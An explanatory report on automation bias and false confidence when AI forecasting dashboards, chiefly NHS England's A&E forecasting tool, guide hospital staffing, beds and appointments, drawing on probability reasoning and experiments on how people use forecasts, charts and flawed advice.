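# Automation bias and false confidence when AI dashboards guide hospital resource allocation and patient access

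## How a hospital prediction becomes a decision about staff, beds or appointments

Hospital managers decide every day where staff, beds, equipment and appointments go. This is called resource allocation, and it largely determines patient access, meaning whether and how soon a patient gets an appointment, a bed, treatment or follow-up care. Many managers use a dashboard, a screen that shows current figures such as the number of free beds and people waiting. Some dashboards also show predictions, which software computes from past records using the statistical and machine-learning methods that hospitals and governments tend to call AI. These dashboards are a form of decision support, which is software that informs a decision a person still has to make.

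Staff can follow a wrong prediction or overlook a patient whom the software never flagged, and a hospital can keep trusting a tool whose benefit nobody has shown. Most research on such errors concerns advice about a single patient, in diagnosis or prescribing, and far less concerns allocation dashboards. One such dashboard, England's forecasting tool for emergency departments, has a detailed public record, but that record consists mostly of official documents and ministers' answers and includes no observations of managers using the tool.

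### What hospitals predict

In the simplest case, emergency demand, the software estimates how many people will arrive or need a bed on a given day. Bed and discharge dashboards combine information about current patients with estimates of when they will leave. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) lists bed management, theatre scheduling and more timely discharge among the benefits the British government expects from that platform. The platform connects the separate records of National Health Service (NHS) organisations and also hosts the emergency forecasting tool.

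Other dashboards score individual patients. Some rank patients by risk, for example the chance of returning to hospital within a month, and staff give a limited number of follow-up calls to those at the top. Others estimate the probability that a patient will miss a booked appointment, and the clinic may then ring the patient or book a second person into the same slot. A wrong no-show prediction harms one patient, who turns up on time and finds somebody else in the slot, whereas an emergency forecast that is too low spreads the harm across everyone who arrives that day. In *Accident and Emergency Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) says the government also supports AI tools for appointments and scheduling. The emergency forecasting tool does not schedule patients.

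### The NHS emergency forecasting tool

NHS England, the body that oversees the health service in England, began work on the tool in April 2021 with Faculty, a private AI company. It has owned and maintained the tool alone since Faculty's contract ended in April 2023. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) records this history and is the fullest public description of what goes into the forecasts. At first the tool covered only admissions, the patients who go on from accident and emergency (A&E) to a hospital bed. In October 2024 NHS England added attendances, which include everyone who arrives at A&E. The tool forecasts daily counts one to three weeks ahead for a single hospital site, a trust (the organisation that runs one or more hospitals) or larger areas up to the whole country. Admissions forecasts are also available by broad age band.

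Every NHS trust in England can use the tool. In a press release of 28 December 2025, *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, the government reported 170 active users across 50 organisations each month, an average of three to four per organisation. Two of the organisations it names are integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local care but don't run hospitals, so the figure covers fewer than 50 hospital trusts.

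### From records to a forecast

A bed manager may want to know how many people aged 65 or over her hospital will admit through A&E on a Thursday two weeks from now.

NHS England bases the prediction on two sets of patient records, one of emergency visits and one of hospital stays, and on the totals that trusts report about their A&E departments. Codes replace patients' identities in the patient records. The hospital-stay records and trust totals supply much of the history but do not arrive daily, so live emergency records fill in the latest days. From the patient records, the software uses only the date, the site, the patient's age and whether A&E admitted the patient. It leaves out ethnicity, gender and the reason for admission. It also uses temperature and bank holidays.

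A trust that enters admissions late, or changes how it counts short stays, distorts the historical data before any modelling starts. NHS England recognises poor source data as a risk, rates the likelihood of harm as remote and its severity as significant, and relies on its existing checks of the source datasets.

Omitting these fields protects privacy, and a count of beds may not need them, but their absence limits what a manager can do with the number. NHS England explains the tool's use of weather data with the example of icy days, when more people fall and hospitals need more plaster technicians. But a model without reasons for admission cannot distinguish a broken hip from pneumonia, so the manager has to estimate the mix of cases herself. It is also impossible to check from the tool's inputs alone whether its errors affect one ethnic group more than another.

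The next choice is the target, the quantity that the model predicts. Admissions are a record of what a hospital did, which differs from what patients needed: on a day with no free beds, doctors may send home someone whom they would have kept in on a quieter day. (Other tools use proxy targets, such as cost, that lie further from need.) Admissions also differ from occupied beds, which is what a bed manager runs out of. Over a long enough period,

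average occupied beds = average admissions per day × average length of stay in days.

A hospital with 50 admissions a day and an average stay of 6 days needs 300 beds. If the average stay rises to 6.5 days, for example because care homes stop taking patients, it needs 325, and even a perfect forecast of admissions would not predict the extra 25. NIHR ARC West's *Forecasting unplanned admissions* (2023) describes a separate model, which researchers built with North Bristol NHS Trust, that forecast bed occupancy less well than admissions because it is harder to predict how long a patient will stay.

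Then comes the model itself. On a public page about it, NHS England's *Accident and Emergency (A&E) Forecasting Tool*, the agency describes a Bayesian hierarchical time-series model inspired by Prophet, a forecasting method from Facebook. A time series is a run of counts in date order. A model of Prophet's kind splits the run into parts and puts them back together for a future date, in outline:

expected admissions = long-term trend + weekly and yearly pattern + holiday effect + weather effect.

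"Hierarchical" means that the model estimates these parts for many sites together, grouped by trust and region. Such models usually pull the estimates for a small site with erratic numbers towards its group's average, which steadies them but can mislead if the site really is unusual. "Bayesian" means that the model keeps a range of plausible values for each part, weighted by how well they fit the data and the starting assumptions. A sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many combinations of values from these ranges. Each combination gives a figure for the Thursday, and the spread of the figures shows how uncertain the forecast is.

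All of this assumes that the coming weeks will resemble the past. That assumption failed during COVID-19, and the North Bristol team had to recalibrate its model afterwards. The weather term has a similar but smaller weakness, because nobody knows the temperature three weeks ahead and the model has to use a forecast or a seasonal average. Flu is harder to account for. The government's press release presents the tool as help with a record flu season, but NHS England's list of data sources includes no figures on flu in the community, so an outbreak can affect the forecast only once it has begun to fill hospitals. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article about clinical decision support, warns that a usually reliable system may keep making confident predictions when its input is unlike anything in its training data.

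The output is a forecast with intervals. Suppose the central figure for the Thursday is 30 admissions, with a 50% interval of 26 to 34 and a 95% interval of 19 to 41. NHS England lets users choose between the two and notes that the wider one is less specific but more likely to be right. Over a three-week forecast, the actual number should fall outside a well-calibrated 50% interval on ten or eleven of the 21 days, and outside a 95% interval on about one. Chance has a larger relative effect in small groups. The dashboard can show counts as low as five people in an age band, and if the true daily average is five, chance alone will make the counts vary between about one and ten, however good the model is.

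### How accurate the tool is

NHS England's headline claim is that the tool "has been shown to be approximately twice as accurate" as a baseline model at predicting admissions. The claim appears in *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*, a promotional account from about 2023, when nine trusts had piloted the tool and 123 had access to it. The account does not name the baseline model or give the tool's error in patients per day. The claim does not cover the attendance forecasts, which were introduced later.

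Both gaps matter to the bed manager. "Twice as accurate" most naturally means that the average error is half as large. If a tool cuts that error from 8 patients a day to 4, it is good enough to plan a shift around. Cutting it from 40 to 20 also halves the error, but would still leave a ward's worth of patients without beds. It is also easier to outperform a model that repeats last week's figure than an experienced site manager.

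The North Bristol researchers did state what they compared their forecasts with. HDR UK's *Can we accurately forecast non-elective bed occupancy and admissions in the NHS?* reports that their estimates of A&E admissions were closer to the true number than those of the trust's existing system more than 95% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much closer they were, and the test covered only one trust from 29 January to 14 March 2020, just before the first COVID-19 lockdown. Still, a manager in Bristol could use the result to decide whether to prefer the new forecast to the existing one, whereas a manager elsewhere can't make that decision from NHS England's claim.

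### From the screen to the ward

The NHS dashboard shows past admissions and the forecast on one chart. It also breaks the forecast down by how much each part of the model contributes, so a manager can see, for instance, that cold weather has pushed Thursday's figure up. The breakdown explains only the model's calculation. A local norovirus outbreak has no component of its own, but the manager may still get the impression that nothing is missing.

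An accuracy monitor lets users pick a past date and overlay the forecast made then on the admissions that followed. NHS England calls this "an extra level of assurance", and it is a real safeguard, since a manager can see if last month's forecasts ran low. But it is easy to read too much into the results. Two good weeks in October are weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate in the first week of January, and the surge days when a forecast matters most are too rare to test with a handful of charts.

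Operational planners, bed and site managers, emergency consultants, and regional and national NHS teams decide what to do with the prediction. The health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026), in *Accident and Emergency Departments*, a set of written answers to Parliament, called the tool "one additional source of information" for local decisions. Managers may not treat it that way on a busy afternoon. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. That finding comes from outside bed management, but site managers will recognise the conditions.

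Trusts then use the forecasts to plan shifts and bed space, according to Jacobs in *AI to help cut A&E waiting times*, a news report for the broadcaster LBC. NHS England suggests moving resources to elective (planned) care when the forecast is low. If the forecast is too high, the hospital pays nurses it did not need, or postpones operations it could have done. If it is too low, emergency patients wait on trolleys while planned patients occupy the beds.

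According to the data protection assessment, there is "no risk to individuals" from the data in the tool because it will not influence decisions about any individual's care. That is a reasonable claim about privacy, but it would be wrong about safety. In the same passage, NHS England expects patients to benefit because hospitals will plan their staffing better, which means that a forecast can also harm patients if it leads to worse staffing.

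Acting on a forecast can also change the data used to judge it. Suppose the forecast for Thursday is high and the manager opens an extra ward. With beds free, doctors admit some borderline patients they would otherwise have sent home, so admissions are high and the forecast looks right. The government says that the tool trains constantly on seasonal health data, so those admissions can become part of the history behind next winter's forecasts. This feedback should be weak for attendances, because the forecast does not affect who becomes ill or injured. It can be strong where staff act on individual patients. If a nurse rings a patient whom the software rated a likely no-show and the patient then comes, the prediction looks wrong in the record, even though it prompted the call that may have brought her in.

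### Names for the errors

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines it as using automated cues instead of vigilantly seeking information, and divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. The table restates these terms for hospital work in general and adds false confidence and under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias.

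| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and discounting contrary information | A bed manager sticks to a low forecast although two local care homes have just reported flu outbreaks. |
| Commission error | Acting on automated advice that is wrong | A manager cancels an agency nurse because the dashboard shows a quiet night, and the night is busy. |
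| Omission error | Missing a problem because the tool did not flag it | A discharge team never rings a frail patient at home because she was not on the high-risk list. |
| Under-reliance | Ignoring automated advice that is right | A manager dismisses a correct surge warning because the last one was a false alarm. |
| False confidence in a prediction | Being surer of a number than the evidence allows | A planner reads "30 admissions" as a fact and keeps exactly 30 beds free. |
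| False confidence in a benefit | Being surer that a tool helps than the evidence allows | A board renews a forecasting contract because the forecasts are accurate, without asking whether anyone waits less. |

People can rely too little on advice even when it is good. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe in a simulated system, and the students overrode correct warnings about dangerous prescriptions in 8.3% of the scenarios with such warnings.

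These terms are easier to apply to a drug alert, which is right or wrong, than to a forecast, which gives a range of likely outcomes. If 38 people come, that is consistent with a forecast of 30 with a 95% interval of 19 to 41, and a manager who planned for 30 and ran short may still have made a reasonable decision. A single shortage therefore does not demonstrate automation bias. To show it, a researcher would need to know what the manager would have done without the tool, or that she had better information and ignored it. Lyell and colleagues could compare decisions made with and without the tool because each student also worked through scenarios with no decision support.

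### Whether the tool shortens waits

The tool's official aim is to reduce patient wait times, according to the government's guidance on its *AI Exemplars programme*, a list of showcase projects. In the December 2025 press release, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the tool "is getting patients the care they need faster".

A month later, on 29 January 2026, Ahmed told Parliament that the health department had not formally assessed how AI demand prediction affects waiting times or staff workload, and that trusts should evaluate such tools themselves. In another answer that day, Ahmed wrote that the department had not assessed its cost or value either. Ahmed also said that NHS England was running an internal evaluation, that the work so far had dealt with technical robustness, data quality and usability, and that the government had no plans for an independent evaluation. Web and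 news searches up to December 2026 found no published study of the tool's effect on waiting times.

Ahmed explained the gap by noting, correctly, that many things besides forecasting influence waiting times. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence of shorter waits. A hospital that fixes its rotas six weeks ahead can do little with a three-week forecast except hire agency staff, if any are available. A hospital whose beds are full of patients waiting for a care-home place may know exactly how many people will arrive on Thursday but have no beds for them. The accuracy monitor cannot detect either problem because it only compares the forecast with admissions.

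Powell records similar concerns about the strength of the evidence for the benefits of the platform that hosts the tool, while NHS England and the main supplier, Palantir, say the platform is improving services. The government has until the end of December 2026 to decide whether to extend the contract.

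## Theory and experiments on forecast uncertainty, display and allocation

Simple probability theory shows that an accurate forecast can still lead a manager to put staff in the wrong place. The right decision depends on how far off the forecast might be and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A point forecast, a single predicted number without its likely error, leaves out both. Experiments are needed to show whether people decide better when they see the uncertainty, and most of the relevant ones did not involve hospital allocation. In those, students made hypothetical decisions about salting roads, people rated graphs, and hospital managers read charts of past waiting times. One experiment asked nurses and doctors to assign staff and rooms on a simulated labour ward.

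### How a point forecast sends staff to the wrong site

Suppose a trust runs two hospitals and has one spare team of nurses for Thursday. The dashboard shows 60 expected admissions at hospital A and 52 at hospital B, so the manager sends the team to A. How often will B turn out to be busier?

Assume that the actual number at each site equals the forecast plus an error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ. Assume also that the error at one site has no connection with the error at the other. The difference between the sites, B minus A, then follows a normal distribution too, with an average of 52 − 60 = −8 and a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²) = σ√2. B is busier whenever the difference is above zero, so

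P(B busier than A) = Φ(−8 / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If σ is 12, the probability is 0.32. If σ is 5, it is 0.13. The manager therefore picks the less busy site on about one such day in three with the poorer forecast and one in eight with the better one, and a screen of point forecasts shows 60 and 52 in both cases.

A standard deviation of 5 is hard to achieve at this scale. If patients fall ill independently, a daily count averaging 60 varies by chance alone with a standard deviation of about √60, or 7.7. Someone who knew each site's true average would still pick the wrong site on roughly one day in five.

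The result also depends on the assumption that the two sites' forecast errors are uncorrelated. An unexpected cold snap raises admissions at both sites, which makes it easier to predict which will have more. If ambulances that A turns away go to B, the errors move in opposite directions and the prediction becomes harder. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

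| Forecast errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that B is busier |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 12, no correlation | 17.0 | 0.32 |
| σ = 5, no correlation | 7.1 | 0.13 |
| σ = 12, correlation 0.5 | 12.0 | 0.25 |
| σ = 12, correlation −0.5 | 20.8 | 0.35 |

Managers do make such comparisons. NHS England's emergency forecasting tool lets users select a region and compare the forecasts for places within it. The tool's intervals are much better than a bare number, but separate intervals for two sites don't show how their errors are correlated, so a manager can't use them to work out which row of the table applies.

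### Why the busier site can be the wrong choice

Sending staff to the busier site is not always the right aim. Suppose each site has enough nurses for 60 admissions and σ is 12. Site A then has a 50% chance of running short and site B a 25% chance. If the spare team would prevent a shortage wherever it went, the harm it is expected to prevent is

- at A: 0.50 × the harm of a shortage at A
- at B: 0.25 × the harm of a shortage at B.

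When shortages are equally harmful, the team should go to A. When a shortage at B would do more than twice as much harm, it should go to B, even though the forecast is right and A will probably be busier. That could easily happen if A has a neighbouring hospital ten minutes away that can take its ambulances and B is an hour from anywhere. (The example treats a shortage of one nurse and a shortage of ten as the same, which a real plan should not.)

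Costs also determine how many beds to staff at a single site. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many people will buy one. One more staffed bed is worth having as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by the cost of not having it, exceeds the chance of not needing it multiplied by the cost of leaving it empty. The best plan is therefore to staff enough beds to meet demand with probability

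cost of a missing bed / (cost of a missing bed + cost of an empty bed).

If a missing bed does three times as much harm as an empty one, the hospital should staff to the 0.75 quantile of forecast demand. For site A, that means 68 beds when σ is 12 and 63 when σ is 5. Staffing exactly 60 beds is right only if a missing bed and an empty one are equally harmful, which few emergency physicians would accept.

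An interval gives the manager some of the information she needs. Demand should exceed the upper end of a 50% interval on one day in four, assuming equal chances of landing above and below the interval, so the upper end is the right number of beds for the hospital above, where a missing bed is three times as bad as an empty one. The upper end of a 95% interval suits a hospital where a missing bed is 39 times as bad. Someone still has to choose this ratio, which is not in the admissions data, for instance by deciding how many postponed hip operations are as bad as one elderly patient spending the night on a trolley.

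### From individual probabilities to a number of beds

The NHS tool forecasts whole days from past counts. To forecast the next few hours, a hospital can instead use what it knows about the patients already in its emergency department. A real-time admission model estimates each patient's probability of admission from information such as age, arrival by ambulance, vital signs and test results, and updates the estimate as new information comes in.

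A bed manager needs to know how many patients will need a bed more than which ones, so the software combines the individual probabilities into a distribution for the total. For example, three patients might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability that all three need a bed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the probability that none does is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. Adding up the other combinations gives a 41% chance that the hospital needs one bed and a 46% chance that it needs two. The expected number of beds is the sum of the three probabilities, 1.6.

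A working model must also multiply each patient's probability of admission by the chance that it will happen within the planning period, such as the next four hours, because a patient who arrived five minutes ago is unlikely to reach a ward by then. It must also account for people who have not arrived yet, usually with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, based on recent numbers for that time of day. The result is a probability for each possible number of beds needed.

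A dashboard that shows only the expected number of admissions hides much of the uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose two emergency departments in different hospitals each have 20 patients and no new arrivals. In one, every patient has a 50% chance of admission. In the other, ten patients have a 95% chance and ten have a 5% chance. Both expect 10 admissions, but if each hospital has 12 free beds, the first has a 13% chance of needing more than that and the second has a chance of less than 1%. The manager of the first hospital has reason to open more beds or hold back a planned operation, but she can't see this from the expected number alone.

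Even the full distribution can give false confidence, because the calculation treats patients as independent, as if errors in their probabilities mostly cancelled out. They don't cancel if one factor affects all the patients, such as a cautious doctor on duty or a change in admission policy. If the model overstates each of 20 patients' chance of admission by ten percentage points, the forecast is two beds too high, and the displayed spread doesn't account for that error.

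### Whether people use the uncertainty

The argument for showing uncertainty assumes that people can use it. Psychologists have tested this assumption with a decision much like whether to call in an extra nurse, in which people pay a modest sum now or risk a larger loss later. The title of Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, states the main result. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three experiments in detail.

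Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 simulated winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, while not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. If the probability of frost is p, not salting costs $6,000 × p on average, so it is better to salt whenever p is above one sixth, or about 17%. Students who managed their budget well earned a few real dollars.

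The first experiment had 304 participants, who all saw a forecast temperature. One group saw only that. A second also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 "days like this". The fourth group saw a recommendation to salt or not, which followed the 17% rule without stating it. The table gives the results from LeClerc for the students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Its last two columns cover nights when the chance of frost was close to 17%.

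| Shown with the temperature | Average cost above the best choice, per day | Trust in forecasts (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% (wrong) | Did not salt when it was 17–23% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |

The percentage cut the avoidable cost by about a third, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation between students. It also helped when LeClerc doubled the average forecast error for half of the days. The avoidable cost then rose to $521 a day for students who saw only the temperature and to $355 for those who saw the percentage.

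This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a probability, but the benefit depended on seeing the more accurate forecasts first. Among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, showing a probability made no significant difference, and they later trusted the accurate forecasts less than the other students did. If a hospital introduces a forecasting tool during a chaotic winter, staff may still distrust it in spring, when it works well.

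The other qualification is that when the chance of frost was around 20% (last column), students who saw the percentage were the least likely to salt, even though they should have. One chance in five looks small to someone who hasn't compared the cost of salt with the penalty, and only two of the 155 students who received a percentage or frequency described doing so when LeClerc asked about their strategy. Those in the percentage group who named a cut-off put it at 31% on average. A bed manager who sees a 20% chance of running out of beds could make the same mistake, so a dashboard that shows a probability should probably also show the level at which the hospital has decided to act.

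Participants under-relied on the recommendation, which had surprisingly little effect on its own even though it was correct by the 17% rule. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc told some of them how the software calculated its recommendation and others why following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation significantly lowered their costs or raised their trust. However, students given advice without an explanation made somewhat fewer errors near the cut-off than students given no advice (35% against 41%).

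A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the recommendation with a percentage or frequency. The average expected cost was $1,034 or $1,054 a day for students who saw the combination, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination is valuable. But no group in that experiment saw the uncertainty without the recommendation, so the recommendation may have added nothing. Students with the combination failed to salt at low but important probabilities about as often as those without it.

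These results support using confidence signals as a safeguard, but conditions in hospitals are harder. LeClerc built the task so that the stated probabilities matched how often frost occurred, and the students learned the outcome immediately. A hospital's probabilities may be wrong, and a manager who opens a ward never finds out exactly what would have happened without it.

### Attractive charts

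Trust rose in LeClerc's main experiment when students had better information, but it can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Lin and Thornton (2021), in *Fooled by beautiful data*, collected graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, and found in three studies that people trusted more beautiful graphs more. That could be sensible, since careful researchers might also draw more beautiful graphs, so a fourth study varied beauty and misleadingness separately. It found that beauty affected trust but misleadingness did not.

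A polished commercial dashboard may seem more credible to hospital staff than a site manager's spreadsheet, regardless of which has been more accurate. Lin and Thornton did not test hospital dashboards, and rating a graph is different from moving nurses because of it. Managers who use a forecast every day can also compare it with what happened, which someone looking at a graph in the news usually can't. The finding is most relevant before managers have that experience, when they watch a supplier's demonstration or ask staff in a pilot whether they trust the new dashboard. High trust at that stage may partly reflect the dashboard's design.

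### Control charts and colour ratings

Dashboards also help managers judge whether something has changed. If more patients than usual waited over four hours last month, the cause could be a real problem or an ordinary fluctuation. A manager who mistakes a fluctuation for a real problem may move staff unnecessarily.

A red-amber-green rating compares the latest figure with a target and colours it accordingly. It is a quick and useful way to see whether the hospital met the target, but it is poor at showing change. Suppose a department's true average is better than its target by half a standard deviation of its monthly results, and red means any month that misses the target. The department will turn red in about three months out of ten even if nothing has changed. A control chart plots the figures over time, with a line for the average and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations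 away. Points between the limits are probably ordinary variation, while a point outside them is worth investigating.

*The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) tested such charts on 47 senior staff, mostly consultants and managers, at one NHS trust. The charts showed the percentage of emergency patients who waited more than four hours in each of 12 months. Of the staff who saw control limits, 63% correctly identified whether any month fell outside chance variation, compared with 4% without the limits.

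Of the staff without limits, 78% said they could not tell, which is a fair response to a chart that lacks the necessary information. Wrong answers were about equally common in the two groups, at 17% without limits and 13% with them. The limits mainly helped people who would otherwise have recognised that they could not tell, so the gap between the groups does not prove that ordinary charts mislead managers.

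The limits also affected what staff said they would do. When asked whether they would really investigate the latest month, 68% of those with limits chose the statistically recommended course, compared with 39% of those without. Among 170 university students, the limits helped people spot unusual months (64% against 13%) but made no significant difference to whether they would investigate. Schmidtke and her co-authors suggest that the students may not have appreciated how costly investigations are or how often data look odd by chance.

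In an earlier trial by Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse, *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004), each health service board member saw three displays of different providers' 30-day death rates, either as league tables or as funnel charts, which are control charts for comparing organisations of different sizes. According to Schmidtke and colleagues, members who saw league tables wanted to investigate an average of 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6 providers in the three displays, while those who saw funnel charts chose 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Investigating fewer providers saves money and staff time if the extra investigations would have been into chance differences, but it is no benefit if a dangerous hospital goes unnoticed as a result.

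Neither experiment included red-amber-green ratings, so the case against them rests on statistical reasoning and on results for other displays that also hide chance variation. Many boards nonetheless see these ratings. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 review of hospital board papers in England that found no control charts in 75 of 217 cases. Most of the data appeared as colour ratings or as comparisons between two points in time.

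Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues then tested whether training would increase hospital boards' use of control charts. They randomly assigned 16 hospitals, of which 15 took part, to receive the training either immediately or later. Board members had a 90-minute session and data analysts a three-hour one. The share of charts in board papers that were control charts rose by 29 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 30 points in the others, probably because a national campaign was promoting control charts everywhere. The trial was also too small to establish whether training had an effect. The estimated difference after training was 9 points in favour of the trained hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval from −34 to 52. Because the trial only counted charts, it could not show whether boards made better decisions with them.

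### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

None of these experiments involved assigning hospital staff or beds. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) came much closer in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*. They asked 24 nurses and doctors to act as the resource nurse on a simulated labour ward, who assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms. The simulation was originally a hospital training tool.

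Each participant played four ten-minute rounds, each covering four hours on the ward. From time to time, either a small humanoid robot or a computer gave spoken advice, which also appeared as text on the screen, and the participant had to accept or reject it. The advice was good in two rounds and bad in the other two, and participants did not know which. The good advice came from a machine-learning model trained on more than 3,000 decisions by seven experienced resource nurses. For the bad advice, the researchers used the model's lowest-ranked options, which included impossible assignments, such as putting a patient in an occupied room, and poor ones, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already busy.

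Staff accepted 26 of 204 bad suggestions from the robot (13%) and 21 of 214 from the computer (10%). They rejected 20 of 208 good suggestions from the robot (10%) and 27 of 203 from the computer (13%). Neither difference between robot and computer was statistically significant. Overall, staff accepted bad suggestions (commission errors) about as often as they rejected good ones, in roughly one case in nine each. They also noticed the difference in quality, rating their trust at 5.2 out of 7 after good rounds and 3.2 after bad ones.

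Experience with good advice may have made staff less careful. In the third round, participants who had just had two rounds of good advice accepted 9 of 51 bad suggestions from the computer (18%). In the second round, participants who had already had one round of bad advice accepted 4 of 60 (7%). By the fourth round, participants accepted only 3 of 55. This fits the theory that people check a system less after it has been reliable, and suggests that they can quickly become careful again if the errors continue. But the evidence is weak. Gombolay and colleagues report a p-value of 0.036 for the difference between 18% and 7%, which corresponds to a one-sided test. The two-sided test they use for their main comparisons would give about 0.07. Their test also treats every suggestion as a separate observation, although all 829 observations came from the same 24 people.

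Staff on a real ward might do better or worse than those in the experiment. Half of the experiment's advice was bad, and some of it was absurd, so staff had good reason to stay alert. A hospital would not keep a tool that was wrong that often, and a better tool's rarer errors may be easier to miss. But a resource nurse on her own ward would know her colleagues and patients, and might catch errors that a participant in a simulation couldn't. The experiment also had no rounds without advice, so it can't show how many of the bad decisions staff would have made anyway. It didn't test omission errors either, because the system never failed to flag a problem that staff then had to find themselves.

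Gombolay's results are still the most direct evidence described here, because the participants were hospital staff and the decisions were about nurses and rooms. The results apply less well to forecasts. Anyone who checks can see that a suggestion to put a patient in an occupied room is wrong, and Gombolay's participants had to press a button to accept or reject it. A forecast of 52 admissions at a site that will have 70 looks reasonable on the day, and the manager can act on it without explicitly deciding to trust it. Testing whether bed managers rely on bad forecasts in this way would require having them plan from good and bad admission forecasts, with and without intervals, and none of these experiments did so.

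## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To test whether people rely too heavily on software, researchers usually give them some deliberately wrong advice and measure how often they follow it. In medicine, most of these experiments have been about diagnosis, where one clinician judges one image or written case and the researchers already know the answer. None of them involved beds, rotas or waiting lists, so they are only indirect evidence about allocation dashboards.

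### Limited attention

Much of automation bias may come from limited attention rather than misplaced trust. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together studies of complacency, in which operators check an automated system too rarely while other tasks compete for their attention, and studies of automation bias, in which people using decision aids make commission and omission errors. They argue that these problems overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention.

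Suppose a bed manager rings the wards every afternoon to check the dashboard's forecast. After several weeks of accurate forecasts, she stops ringing and spends the time on the ambulance queue. Nothing goes wrong at first, so she doesn't resume the calls. When a forecast is wrong, she misses the warning signs on the wards. Even if she does ring, she may hear that discharges are running late but give this little weight because the screen looks normal. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, so a second person looking at the same screen may not catch the error.

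Some of this inattention is sensible. If the calls take 20 minutes, a badly wrong forecast costs staff ten hours of extra work, and the calls would catch half of the bad forecasts in time, then they save time on average only if the forecast is badly wrong more often than

20 / (0.5 × 600) = 0.067,

or about one day in 15. (If bad forecasts also harm patients, the calls are worth making at a much lower failure rate.) The manager's difficulty is that she doesn't know the failure rate. A tool that fails one day in 15 still has a 25% chance of getting through 20 days without a failure.

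Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from many fields with a focus on healthcare. Most studies showed that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. Suppose clinicians working alone get 20 of 100 cases wrong. If the software corrects ten of those errors but misleads the clinicians in four other cases, they get 14 wrong, which is a clear improvement even though the software has left four patients worse off. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, which applies the research to government decisions, the review covered 74 papers and described automation bias as "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields".

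*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that AI can improve results overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

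That average includes the cases in which the software was wrong, but it can't show how radiologists handled them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with a simulated AI. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

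The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating. The last two columns are averages of the first two, weighted for a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, like the simulated one, and for a system that is wrong in 5%. The averages assume that radiologists would rely on both systems equally.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, if 30% are wrong | Overall, if 5% are wrong |
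|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating in over half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that this group had more than 15 years of practice on average. The last column shows what hospitals could miss if they audit only overall accuracy. With a system that is usually right, junior and senior staff would look almost equally accurate, although the juniors gave the right answer less than half as often as the seniors when the system was wrong.

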